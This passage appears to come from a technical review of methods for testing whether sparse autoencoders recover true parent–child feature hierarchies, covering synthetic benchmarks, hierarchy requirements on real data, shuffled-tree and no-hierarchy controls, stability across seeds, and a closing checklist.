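Steps 2 and 3 make children rarer, so their initial probabilities are higher to compensate. With target rates of 20% for "dog" and 5% for each of two breeds, the correction raises the initial probability of "labrador" to 31%, and its final rate is 5.3%. Step 4 makes absorption more likely because parent and child strengths rise and fall together, so one atom can represent both with little error.

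The team trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs did best at detecting the true features and matching their directions, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on detection and direction matching. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. The ranking was the same with a deeper hierarchy.

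These scores evaluate single features, not parent–child links. The true children are also nearly orthogonal to their parents, an arrangement the Matryoshka loss favors anyway. A stricter test would include children such as c₁ + 0.3p and check whether the SAE recovers their angle to p. The earlier toy test by Bussmann and colleagues was easier still, because their SAEs had exactly as many latents as features and training adjusted the sparsity to its true average of 1.23.

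### Requirements for a hierarchy on real data

For real activations, where nobody knows the true hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues check whether the learned one behaves as a hierarchy should. They first measure each latent's coherence, the average similarity between the images that activate it, weighted by activation. They then score six requirements:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Share of links in which the child is more coherent than the parent |
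| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the images that most activate different siblings |
| Activation implication | Share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is active too |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent's activation is at least as large |
| Frequent refinement | Share of the parent's active inputs on which some child is active |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, when some child is active |

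In the human-made class hierarchy of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, 94% of links met the abstractness requirement, so this measure responds to a real hierarchy.

The team trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents and three random seeds. The inputs came from CLIP, from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and from Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. The H-SAE has an explicit tree. For the other types, the team inferred the links from conditional activation with a threshold of 0.9, so activation implication is high by construction. The table shows averages for CLIP.

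| SAE | Latents in the graph | At the third level or deeper | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, inconsistent activation strengths |
| EWG-SAE (a separate sparsity weight per group of latents) | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | Mostly broad latents, no clear step from general to specific |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | Several levels, frequent refinement |
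| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | No links |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent co-activation, children without clear meaning |

Most graphs thus had only two levels, and the trends were similar for the other two models. A plain TopK SAE already had strong abstractness and sibling similarity, so a hierarchical design has to improve on that baseline. The one deep graph may contain many near-duplicates, because about 1,700 of its latents had a sibling so similar that the two were active together on more than half the inputs that activated either.

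Every type with a graph on CLIP also showed what the team calls soft absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. The average correlation between the two activations was positive for every type, but each type had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation.

Ancestor mixing can produce this pattern, because a child atom that contains part of the parent's direction lowers the parent's coefficient. A child atom with part of the parent's direction subtracted is also wrong, but it raises the parent's coefficient and improves the scores. With the intended atoms, the labrador vector p + 1.5c₁ has the code (1, 1.5), which violates dominance. With a unit-length child atom along c₁ − 0.5p, the code is (1.75, 1.68), which satisfies it. This incorrect atom also makes uncorrelated parent and child strengths look positively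 correlated. A dictionary with the wrong child direction can therefore pass both tests even when the correct dictionary fails them.

### Why the results on H-SAE differ

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that the H-SAE learns a meaningful hierarchy. But in Grandien and colleagues' tests, the coherence of its latents was close to random. The H-SAE's abstractness score was near zero, where random scores would give 0.5, so parents were nearly always more coherent than their children.

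The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. The H-SAE paper's numerical tests of interpretability, on absorption and translated sentences, concern the top-level latents. For the children, the paper gives selected examples, such as a "marriage" parent with children for divorce and engagement, and shows only cases where the child is strongly active. Grandien and colleagues scored every link, and some children can be meaningful even if most are not.

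The training setups differed too. The original H-SAE learned from text and had up to 16,384 parents, 32 of them active at a time, so an average parent was active on 0.2% of tokens. With 361 parents and 32 active, an average parent is active on 9% of images. A parent active that often is likely to mix several subjects, and its 16 children may not separate them sensibly. The architecture also seems sensitive to preprocessing. When the original team trained it on Gemma's word vectors, the features were meaningful only after whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance.

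The systematic scores are stronger evidence about child features in general than selected examples are, but they apply only to the configuration that Grandien and colleagues trained. Applying their measures to the original text-trained H-SAEs, with text embeddings in place of image embeddings, would answer much of the question.

### Changing the tree or its weights

The most direct control is to give the method a wrong tree. If training can put any feature at any node, the tree has to be shuffled after training, because shuffling it beforehand only renames the nodes. A researcher can keep the learned atoms, move the children to random parents, retrain the encoder and compare the error with that of the original tree. If the error hardly rises, the original links carried little information.

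Neither Grandien and colleagues nor the H-SAE paper reports this control. The H-SAE ablations removed two loss terms and the whitening step but kept the tree, and the team judged the results by eye. Jenatton and colleagues compared tree shapes on image patches, but only by reconstruction error.

*Tree SAE* compared the children in its learned tree with an equal number found by masked cosine similarity in the same SAE. The learned tree had slightly more valid pairs. This is weak evidence that the hierarchy comes from the data, because the gate guarantees activation coverage for the tree's own links. Randomly reassigned children would be a clearer baseline.

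As a control for their set of 197 reusable latents, Martin-Linares and Ling replaced the frozen encoder directions with random ones. Training drove the activity of the latents with random directions toward zero, whereas the selected latents stayed in use.

Changing the penalty weights shows which parts of the dictionary the penalty determines, such as the child atom's tilt toward its parent under the L2 tree norm. The corresponding control for Matryoshka SAEs is to change the prefix sizes or the weight of each level. Several teams have done this, but they compared overall scores and did not check whether the same parent–child links remained.

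### Training on data without a hierarchy

A method that finds a hierarchy among unrelated features will also find one in real data, whether or not one exists. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 100 features with no parent–child relations, some much more common than others. Their ordered SAE, a Matryoshka SAE in which every latent ends a prefix, arranged its latents largely from common to rare, and the rank correlation with the true order was 0.73. An order that looks general-to-specific can therefore come from frequency alone.

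Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and a Matryoshka SAE almost none. When their frequencies varied realistically, TopK recovered 43% and Matryoshka between 7% and 9%. The nested loss probably didn't cause Matryoshka's poor recovery, because BatchTopK SAEs, which lack it, did just as badly. Still, the result shows that a Matryoshka SAE's success on hierarchical data doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

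Neither study checked whether its SAEs would produce false parent–child links. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of their trees but never removed them. Their generator could produce a well-matched control by keeping the directions and frequencies and omitting steps 2 to 4.

For real activations, a researcher could take an SAE's codes, shuffle each latent's activations across tokens independently, and decode the result. This keeps the atoms and their frequencies but removes the relations between them. A new SAE trained on these vectors should yield almost no links, though some will appear by chance. If a link requires the parent to be active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, a latent active on 70% of all inputs would be linked to about 3.5% of the unrelated latents that are active on only 20 inputs.

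Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with random, frozen components on language-model activations. These scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting labels from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). So an SAE can score well on such benchmarks without having learned the right atoms. The same frozen SAEs would be a useful baseline for the hierarchy requirements.

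### What stability across seeds shows

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting both reconstruction loss and how stable an SAE's atoms are across random seeds. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that this stability should be a research priority. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. On artificial data, agreement between runs followed the same trend as agreement with the true features.

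That validation used randomly chosen supports and a dictionary of the right size, conditions under which theory predicts a unique answer. Wang and colleagues' data give a different picture. If two runs made independent errors, the similarity between them would be roughly the square of their similarity to the truth:

| SAE | Similarity to the truth | Expected between runs | Observed between runs |
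|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The estimate is rough because choosing the best match for each atom inflates the similarities. Still, the first three types matched one another more closely than they matched the truth, which suggests that their runs shared errors.

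A training rule can even create perfect stability. A linear autoencoder without a sparsity penalty determines only the space that its atoms span, so different runs can return different atoms. According to *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), adding a nested loss and requiring orthogonal atoms of length 1 leaves one solution, the principal components. These are the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, in order. For the dog data, with the earlier proportions, they point along

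p + 0.29c₁ + 0.29c₂, c₁ − c₂ and c₁ + c₂ − 0.58p.

Every successful run returns these three directions, up to sign, and none of them is "dog", "labrador" or "poodle". A tree prior can also make runs agree on a wrong direction by selecting the same tilted child atom every time.

In Grandien and colleagues' graphs, the numbers of latents and links varied little between seeds. The team took this as a sign that the structures don't depend on the training run, but similar counts don't show that the links are the same. The H-SAE's counts didn't vary at all, because its architecture fixes them, and its child latents were the least meaningful.

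Instability is more informative, because it shows that the data and the training procedure together did not fully determine the hierarchy. The cause may be the objective or the optimization. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) found that training with a deterministic nested loss did not reach the ordered solution efficiently when there were many hidden units.

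In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to study which parts vary between runs. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. The unstable latents were rarer and mattered less for reconstruction. They seldom reappeared individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace in each run. This resembles ancestor mixing within the plane of a parent and its child, but the GPT-2 subspaces were much larger, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A sharper test for a hierarchy would compare the plane of each parent–child pair across runs.

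### A checklist

| Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Recover a known hierarchy, including children that lean toward their parents | The method can't be trusted to find the links or angles in real data |
| Find almost no links in matched data without a hierarchy | The method creates links from frequency, chance or its own structure |
| Keep a labeled parent active on its known children | The children have absorbed the parent, or the dictionary has no clean parent atom |
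| Find a clear meaning in randomly chosen children | The gate enforces co-activation without a meaningful hierarchy |
| Do clearly worse after shuffling the links | The particular links carry little information |
| Keep the same links and angles under other weights or prefix sizes | The prior determines whatever changed |
| Find the same atoms with new seeds | The objective or the optimization leaves the atoms undetermined; if the parent–child planes still match, ancestor mixing is a likely cause |
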